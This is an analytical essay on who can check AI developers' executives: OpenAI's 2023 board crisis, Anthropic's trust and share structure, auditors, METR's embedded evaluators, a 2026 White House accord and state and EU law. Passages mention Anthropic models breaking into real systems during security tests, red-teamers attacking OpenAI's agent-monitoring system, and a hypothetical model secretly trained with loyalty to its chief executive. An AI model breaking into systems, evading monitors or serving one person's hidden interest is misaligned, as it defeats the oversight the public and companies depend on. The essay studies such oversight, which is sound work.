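OpenAI's directors used their strongest power in November 2023, when they fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI was then a charity that controlled a profit-making subsidiary, and its investors had no vote on who sat on the board. Three of the nine directors had left earlier that year, and the others hadn't agreed on replacements. The remaining six were Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

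That autumn, Sutskever sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, which Altman denies. Sutskever later testified that much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he hadn't shown Altman the memo. The directors got information that didn't pass through the chief executive only because two of his senior colleagues were willing to provide it.

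On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

Murati became interim chief executive but soon supported Altman's return. On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research group. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned.

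Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the board.

The employees' threat was credible because Microsoft could hire them all, already had rights to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power. Employees also had money at stake. Investors were preparing to buy some of their shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if OpenAI collapsed.

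### Why the directors lost

In *The Economist* in May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued from these events that a company's self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit, so governments need to regulate AI. On this view, the directors had legal authority over a company whose staff, money and computers could all go elsewhere.

Others blame the directors' poor preparation. The directors had no lasting successor ready and gave employees no evidence to weigh against their loyalty to Altman. Toner has said that the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine it if he found out, but that is a weaker explanation for their silence after the vote.

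Altman's supporters could say that the employees were right, and WilmerHale's finding that his conduct had not required his removal partly supports this. The signatures are weak evidence that they were right, because most employees had no way of knowing what the directors had seen, including the disputed safety approvals, and many stood to lose money.

Better preparation would probably have given the directors more time, because the letter spread over a weekend when nobody had told staff what Altman was alleged to have done. It would not, however, have removed Microsoft's offer. The dismissal had some lasting effect, since Altman returned without a board seat and accepted an investigation. He rejoined the board in March 2024.

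### OpenAI after the recapitalisation

OpenAI reorganised its ownership in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business, and Microsoft received about 27%. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The foundation appoints and can remove all the company's directors, so its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

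State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware not to oppose the plan. In return, it made them several commitments. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The most important commitment for release approvals is that the Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee could therefore still block a release if an executive had raised a threshold to get the model through.

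Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. At the time of the reorganisation, its other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. Altman had left the committee in September 2024. Kolter sits on the foundation's board. He is not on the company's board, but he is allowed to attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.

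This gives Kolter good access to what management tells the board, but less to information that management leaves out. In November 2025, he declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, so outsiders can't judge how readily it would do so.

The foundation's power over the company's directors is weaker than it looks, because the two boards began with almost the same members, including Altman. If the company's directors had decided to tolerate an executive's conduct, the foundation's directors would mostly be reviewing their own decision. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, would not sit on the company's board, but two directors could only raise concerns, because the others could outvote them.

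The undertakings could also change. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable valuation. That was speculation, but voters elect both attorneys general, and a successor might be more willing to agree.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust instead of a charity. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created a special class of stock, Class T, for the trust, which is its only holder. The stock lets the trust choose directors but gives it no claim on profits.

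The trust now elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. It has had this right since February 2026, according to the newsletter article *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted in a forum comment that trust-appointed directors became a majority on 14 April, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic issued its final share prospectus in November. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. Management therefore has no vote on who becomes a trustee. However, the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint someone, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. Advance notice gives management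 a chance to lobby against a candidate, but not to veto one.

Daniela Amodei can sit on Anthropic's nominating committee because Nasdaq, where the company's shares trade, classes it as a "controlled company". KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic has this status because the trust has power over the board, and that the status exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put a manager on the committee, although the trust is meant to oversee management.

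Neil "Buddy" Shah, who has led global health organisations, chairs the trust. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined in January 2026, and Anthropic later announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That weakness matters less for detecting a dishonest executive, which takes judgement and persistence, than for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. The trustees need technical advice from outside the company to make that decision.

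Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy on 29 April 2026 to let its trustees request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. Anthropic needs the trustees' approval for its choice of reviewers, so an executive can't satisfy a sceptical trustee by hiring a friendly firm. The revision also requires regular briefings for the trust.

Anthropic's staff give the briefings, though, so the trustees depend on management to tell them when something is worth reviewing. A small budget for a full-time adviser would reduce that dependence, if the adviser had access to the internal criticism of each Risk Report and to the people who wrote it.

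The trustees also can't veto changes to the safety policy, since the board only has to consult them. If they objected strongly, their remedy would be to replace the directors they had elected, which is a drastic response to a disagreement about a threshold.

### Whether the trust could remove a chief executive

The trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If the trustees learned that he had been secretly using a model without guardrails, they would have to persuade the four directors they elect to vote him out. If those directors refused, the trust could remove them, elect others and wait for the new board to act. Meanwhile he would still be running the company, unless the board had suspended him or restricted his access.

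According to Zinner, filling one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. Any person or group that could withhold that approval could leave the trust with only three directors it had chosen freely, one short of a majority.

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, a supermajority of its investors could end the Long-Term Benefit Trust arrangement. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized the company for not publishing the details and said nobody had shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

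The new share structure moves that power towards insiders. Thezvi reads the filing as allowing the seven co-founders and the employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. Employees have Class E stock, which carries votes on a few matters and no claim on profits. Their voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. That probably gives the most weight to early employees, who have more shares to pledge and may know the founders well.

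If this reading is right, a popular chief executive whom the board had dismissed could lawfully return. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave, whereas at Anthropic a majority of the co-founders and enough employees could vote down the trust. They might use that power well if the directors had made a mistake, but it would give little protection against an executive who had successfully misled both his colleagues and the board.

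Anthropic's co-founders are a real check on any one of them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that they decide by majority vote how to use their joint voting share. Dario Amodei and his sister hold two of the seven votes, so they need two more founders to form a majority.

Anthropic's investors include some of its suppliers, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Amazon and Google together hold about 28% of the company in Class N shares, which carry no general vote, and both sell it computing power. Contracts give several suppliers a say over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that these rights don't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2023 either, but its offer of jobs to OpenAI's staff did much to defeat the directors.

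### How a minority owner can choose the board

Most companies give every share one vote, so a person needs more than half of the votes to be certain of choosing the directors. A company with dual-class shares gives the founders' shares extra votes, often ten each. If a founder owns a fraction s of all the shares, his shares carry v votes each and everyone else's carry one, his part of the total vote is

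vs / (vs + 1 − s).

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder owns 100 of them, with ten votes each, and outside investors own the other 900, with one vote each. The founder owns 10% of the company but has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 52.6%. Since shareholders normally vote on each board seat separately, that majority lets him fill every seat.

| Founder's part of the shares | Part of the votes at ten votes per share |
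|---|---|
| 5% | 34.5% |
| 9.1% | 50% |
| 10% | 52.6% |
| 13% | 59.9% |
| 20% | 71.4% |

A founder whose shares carry ten votes each, when all other shares carry one, keeps a voting majority until his stake falls to one-eleventh of the company, about 9.1%. He can lose control if he sells too many shares or if the company issues many new ones to other people.

Anthropic's founders hold a single Class F share that always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many new shares the company issues. The Class A shares, including those on sale to the public, split the other 49.9%. The founders also own some Class A shares, which add to their majority. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts their combined stake at about 10%. In an ordinary dual-class company, founders with that stake would need about nine votes per share to reach 50.1%.

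This general vote elects only the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The Class F share will eventually expire as founders leave, and the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. On thezvi's reading, the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

### Meta, SpaceX and Google DeepMind

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and controlling shareholder. He owns about 13% of the company but has about 60% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Meta's directors could legally dismiss him as chief executive, but he could vote them out and have a new board reappoint him. An outside director's strongest realistic option is probably to resign and say why.

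Meta's other shareholders can put proposals to a vote but can't pass one that Mark Zuckerberg opposes. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the issue at its annual meetings. A board with the power to overrule Zuckerberg might not have acted sooner, but shareholders could have tried to persuade it.

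Elon Musk has similar control over xAI, which is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. SpaceX's public share offering in June 2026 kept power concentrated in him. If he wanted xAI to release a model over its safety staff's objections, they would have no higher authority inside the company to appeal to.

Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, so its head, Demis Hassabis, has superiors who can overrule or dismiss him. Alphabet can also send in auditors who don't work for him. A parent company is therefore a good check on the head of a laboratory, but it doesn't constrain its own leaders. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had rejected DeepMind's long attempt to obtain a more independent legal structure. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of its votes, though neither is its chief executive.

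| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Chief executive's own votes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust chooses four of seven; founders' share decides the other three | One of seven votes over the founders' share, plus his own stock |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | No control through shares, but he sits on the foundation's board |
| Meta | Shareholders | Majority |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders | Majority |
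| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, as owner | None over the laboratory |

Concentrated control can also protect safety. A founder who can't lose a shareholder vote can cancel a profitable launch without fearing investors, which is part of Anthropic's argument for its structure. But the protection lasts only while the founder wants it. Dividing control among seven people, with a trust choosing most of the board, makes it less likely that one person changing their mind will end that protection.

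### The duty of oversight

Directors who ignore an executive's misconduct may be liable for the harm it does to the company. In 1996 a Delaware court said that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing misconduct to their attention. This duty is named after Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million because its employees had broken laws on payments to doctors.

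Under the test the Delaware Supreme Court set out in 2006, directors breach their duty of oversight if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports. A shareholder has to show bad faith, not just negligence, and the judge in the earlier Caremark case said this kind of claim was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

Procedural rules also make the claim harder to bring. It belongs to the company, so shareholders must usually show that the directors couldn't fairly decide whether to bring it. They need detailed facts to show this, and they need them before the court will order anyone to hand over evidence. Delaware lets shareholders request some company records first, but in March 2025 its legislature limited most requests to formal documents such as board minutes. If an executive briefed directors orally, shareholders would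 find little in those documents.

Courts have let a few claims against directors for poor oversight proceed. In 2015, contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors to go ahead in 2019 because the board allegedly had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety, the central risk of its business. The court also doubted the independence of a director whose career the chief executive's family had helped. Boeing's directors settled a similar claim about aircraft safety for $237.5 million in 2021, and their insurers paid.

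Model safety is arguably as central to an AI developer as food safety is to an ice-cream maker, so a board that never discussed it would be in legal trouble. A board with a safety committee and regular minutes would be fairly well protected from liability, even if the committee accepted whatever the chief executive told it. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for a board committee.

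The duty concerns breaches of law more than risky business decisions. A developer's directors would be more exposed to liability if they ignored evidence that the company was violating SB 53 than if they approved a dangerous but lawful release. That gives directors a reason to take legal requirements more seriously than voluntary promises, or even to prefer them.

In January 2023, a Delaware court extended the duty of oversight to officers. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, McDonald's former head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court ruled that officers must watch for problems within their own areas and report them upwards. A chief executive's area is the whole company, and a head of security's would include access to model weights. The suit failed weeks later, when the court dismissed the claims against the directors and left it to the board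 to decide whether the company should sue Fairhurst.

When one person controls a company, shareholders can find it easier to sue on its behalf, because a court may doubt that directors would sue the person who can remove them. Few oversight claims reach trial, but one against Meta's directors, including Zuckerberg, did in July 2025. It alleged that they had failed to protect users' privacy, and they settled on the second day.

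Shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over the directors' duty to balance profit against the public purpose if they together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough. But courts give directors wide discretion over the balance. A disloyalty claim against an executive who used a model for his own benefit would be simpler.

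### What the public filings disclose

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who holds which votes and how the trust elects directors, so outsiders can now check much of the company's structure. Anthropic submitted the filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* relays a CNBC report that the company warned investors that their interests may differ from those of the founders and the trust, and that removing directors by a shareholder vote could be difficult.

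The listing also brought Anthropic under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which has rules on certified reports, audit committees and whistleblowers. The controlled-company exemption doesn't cover the audit committee, so its members must be independent. If Anthropic told investors that a safeguard was in place when an executive had secretly switched it off, federal law as well as SB 53 might protect an engineer who reported this.

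A newly listed company doesn't have to publish management's assessment of its financial controls until its second annual report, which for Anthropic should mean early 2028. The assessment will cover only controls over the accounts, so a chief executive's standing permission to copy model weights wouldn't count as a weakness unless it affected the figures.

OpenAI has published no comparable document. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports that the company announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft to the regulator. OpenAI added that a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company. Altman said in September that there would be no listing that year. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, the company must make its filing public at least 15 days before it starts promoting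 the shares to investors. Until then, outsiders must rely on the undertakings to the attorneys general and on what OpenAI chooses to publish.

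## Outside auditors, embedded evaluators and legal duties

Outsiders can learn from a share prospectus who holds the votes at an AI company, but not whether its chief executive has been running a model without guardrails. Someone independent must be able to look inside the company and be free to tell others what they find.

### Four kinds of outside check

A reviewer of a risk report reads the company's account of a danger and judges whether the evidence supports it. A procedural auditor compares the company's rules with its records. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has continuing access to the company's internal workings, not only its finished models. A regulator has legal powers and doesn't need the company's permission.

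| Outsider | Usually sees | Can do | What an executive could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer of a risk report | The report, lightly redacted, and answers to questions | Publish disagreements | Anything the report leaves out |
| Procedural auditor | Approvals, minutes and logs | Report a missed step | Misuse that followed the procedure |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal tools, staff and test results | Notice problems early and publish them | Activity on systems the evaluator can't open |
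| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Fine the company, and sometimes restrict a model | Records nobody knows to ask for |

Suppose a chief executive has secretly had a model trained to favour him. The reviewer would probably miss it, because the report wouldn't mention it. The auditor might find an unapproved training run. The evaluator might hear an engineer complain about the run over lunch. A regulator could demand the training records, but only after somebody told it about the run.

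### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Besides requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval, Anthropic sets conditions for anyone who reviews its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and anyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at the company. Anthropic also wants reviewers with reasons to be candid, which rules out a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. That word makes the test lenient, because a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers could still pass.

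Anthropic must send reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. It may withhold passages from them only to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Reviewers may not disclose confidential details such as a model's size, but they may publish anything else, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. They also judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable.

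These are good terms, but Anthropic has to offer a full review in only two situations. The first is when the trust requests one. The second is when a report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the company's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each declare that the redactions go that far. But Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report containing that conclusion.

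Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review should catch a Risk Report that the RSO never approved, but it doesn't cover whether a decision was sound. The policy neither commits Anthropic to publishing the findings nor applies the conflict-of-interest rules to the reviewer. The review may also miss an executive's private use of a model, since that might not break any of the main procedures.

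### METR's review of the February report

METR, the non-profit whose staff member attacked Anthropic's internal monitors, has also reviewed parts of the company's Risk Reports. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research because it couldn't easily do the job of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

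METR began work on 6 March. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of research, and answered questions in a shared chat channel. METR objected mostly to the survey. The lowest possible answer to the most important question was a "<50%" chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would therefore have given the same answer.

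Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had counted one employee as a no even though that employee had never directly answered the question.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests and several months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a field of research. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

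The miscount was small, and nothing suggests that anyone intended it. Directors would be unlikely to catch such an error, however, because they would read the summary and not the 16 answers. METR caught it because Anthropic's staff disclosed the missing answer in correspondence, which a dishonest company would not have done. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with the five employees, so it could do little to check whether anyone had pressed them to change their minds.

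Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, but it didn't do so and made no redactions. METR published the review on 8 May. Even an unused veto can influence a reviewer who expects to need the company's cooperation again. The veto remained in place for a review of another section, published in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight because they had only the internal version of the August report. They expected different terms in future.

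These reviews developed from a trial, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic shared drafts of its report with METR, both with and without redactions. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review.

### The disagreement over the August report

METR had much better access for its next review. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR worked on internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

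In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed, as quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Crossing that threshold is one of the two ways a model can count as "highly capable" under Anthropic's policy, a status that helps make outside review compulsory. METR and Cotra were therefore questioning the judgement that determines when Anthropic must accept outside review.

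According to Rodriguez, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but this time Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster.

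His reason is good, but an executive with something to hide would give the same one. METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material, so readers can tell how much they are taking on trust. The board could also have a second outsider read the full text to confirm that the redactions protect research secrets rather than someone's reputation.

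### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. In it, he committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators regardless of what other companies did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, so the veto that applied to the earlier reviews no longer applies. Anthropic can redact only limited material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

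An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents. METR's *Updates* records that they found several new vulnerabilities. This was useful, but it was a short test of one system. To honour Altman's pledge, OpenAI would have to provide continuing access.

Preparing evidence for outsiders can lead a company to find incidents it missed, as happened at Anthropic. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests, and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff came across a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then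 scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Six people can also read only a small fraction of those 481 million transcripts. If they divided the transcripts among themselves and spent one minute on each, they would need more than 600 years. They must rely on software to select what they read, and if Anthropic supplies the software, they depend on its settings. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. His comparison is fair, though his firm sells security services.

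Employee-level access also may not extend to the chief executive's conversations with a model. If Anthropic's risk assessment teams can't see them, METR's staff probably can't either. The company could make the arrangement work against executives by giving the evaluators access to senior officers' logs, letting them write directly to the independent directors, and setting a term for their work that management can't cut short. Even then, the evaluators could publish a warning about a release but couldn't stop it.

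Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), an opinion piece in a partisan outlet, repeats a *New York Post* report that METR grew out of an organisation led by a former housemate and colleague of Amodei. It alleges that such ties, and links to the effective altruism movement, create opportunities for bias, but it doesn't identify a finding that METR softened. METR's public criticism of the survey and the threshold counts against the allegation. Anthropic's conflict rules cover people who currently share a home with one of its staff, but not old friendships or shared beliefs, so METR could comply even if the account is accurate.

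METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News, though AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so offending a company probably wouldn't threaten its finances. But it can't do its work without access, which a company can withhold less visibly than a fee.

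Giving more outsiders access also gives thieves more places to attack. METR disclosed in August that someone had stolen one of its credentials for using public models, and that attackers had later probed its systems. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. An AI company can reduce this risk by having evaluators work on the company's hardware, as Anthropic does.

### The White House accord, layer by layer

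On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. The one-page accord has four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* gives their wording.

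The first layer is internal controls. Each company commits to monitoring what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models don't break into technical systems. These controls all concern misbehaving models, so a company could carry them out in full without recording what its chief executive asks a model to do.

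In the second layer, an internal team at each company checks that the controls work and that problems get fixed. This resembles internal audit, but the accord doesn't specify who appoints the team's leader or whether the team can go to the board without management's permission. If the team reports to the chief executive, it has the same weakness as Cynthia Cooper's department at WorldCom.

In the third layer, "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working as intended. This could be an accounting firm that reads documents for two weeks or a research group that spends months with the models.

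Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who operate the controls and from both sets of checkers, and must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. This is the most useful layer against a dishonest executive because it lets the auditor report to someone other than that executive. Its value depends on who controls the board, which at Meta is Zuckerberg, who signed the accord himself.

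### What the accord leaves open

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The four layers also don't require anyone to publish an auditor's findings, and they don't expressly let either the auditor or the committee stop a release. A committee might argue that ensuring a fix includes withholding the product until it is fixed, but a chief executive could dispute that.

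Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, made the most detailed criticism. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord calls for independent assessments without specifying who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her examples are a firm that assesses controls it helped design and a firm that agrees to a scope so narrow that customers mistake a limited finding for general approval. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties, defined criteria and independent checks on their work.

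Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from rules that favoured accredited assessors. Such rules might also exclude groups such as METR, whose strength is technical research. Her main point still holds up, and anyone can check it against a one-page text. She concedes that assurance firms and technical evaluators have different skills and that neither can assess everything alone.

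Of the signatories, Anthropic has taken the clearest steps towards the third and fourth layers, with METR's embedded team and a board committee on safety and risk. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment before the accord. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the four companies gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier work. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The professional body for American accountants has announced a joint product with AIUC, an AI certification company, that combines a standard security examination with quarterly tests of AI agents. Desai cites the product as progress but warns that better methods won't make up for assessors who lack expertise or independence.

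The government's next step is a report on AI's risks and opportunities, due at the beginning of February 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that a new interagency "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to produce it.

### What the law requires

Laws can compel an audit that a chief executive doesn't want, but most of them regulate the company and let it set the rules for its own officers.

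Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest on audits, requiring independent audits of frontier developers every year from 2028. An annual audit would detect a forgotten approval or a control that was written down but never put into practice. It would detect an executive's misconduct only indirectly, if the misconduct broke a procedure the auditor was testing. Where the company wrote the procedures, the audit can be no stricter than those procedures, so a developer that never promised to monitor its chief executive could pass without doing so.

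Two California bills concern those who certify or audit AI developers. SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would give certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over harm. That defence might reward good procedures, but it could also protect a company whose executive had deceived the certifier, unless deception voided it. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let the public report their misconduct. It targets dishonest auditors, so it would reach a dishonest executive only through an auditor who had helped him.

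New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's deadline for those reports is 72 hours. The Act doesn't require an outside audit, but the state is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. False statements count as violations, so the Act would apply if a chief executive had his company lie to the state, but the company would pay the penalty.

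The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the main duties or for giving incorrect or misleading answers.

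These powers could uncover an executive's misconduct because the Commission doesn't have to accept a summary. If it suspected that a model had a secret loyalty, it could ask for the model and have its own experts test it. But it would need a reason for that suspicion, and its fines fall on the developer. The Act also deals mainly with models on the EU market, so it might not cover a model that an executive used privately in California and never released. Commitment 8 of the voluntary code, which divides responsibility for risk inside the company, helps more with everyday governance than with executive misconduct.

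Congress could override some of the state rules. In 2026, a federal bill drafted by Anthropic leaked. Nathan Calvin, who had objected to the company's legal compliance framework, claimed that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for federal officials to block a dangerous model. The blogger thezvi thought the bill was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that it was clearly better than no bill.

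### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most audits, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client, and other companies may hear why. Concern about renewing the contract can bias an audit even if nobody offers a bribe.

This is worse when the problem is an executive, because he may influence whether the auditor's contract is renewed. Sarbanes-Oxley partly solves this for listed companies by having independent directors choose the auditor, but the company still pays the fee and management still works with the auditor every day. The accord's board committee could also choose the auditor, although the accord gives it the right to receive the auditor's reports and has no provision on who hires the auditor.

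The incentive is simple to write down. Suppose an auditor would gain g in future fees by hiding a finding. A second team rechecks a fraction r of audits and always detects a false one, and an auditor who is caught loses L. Concealment doesn't pay if

rL > g.

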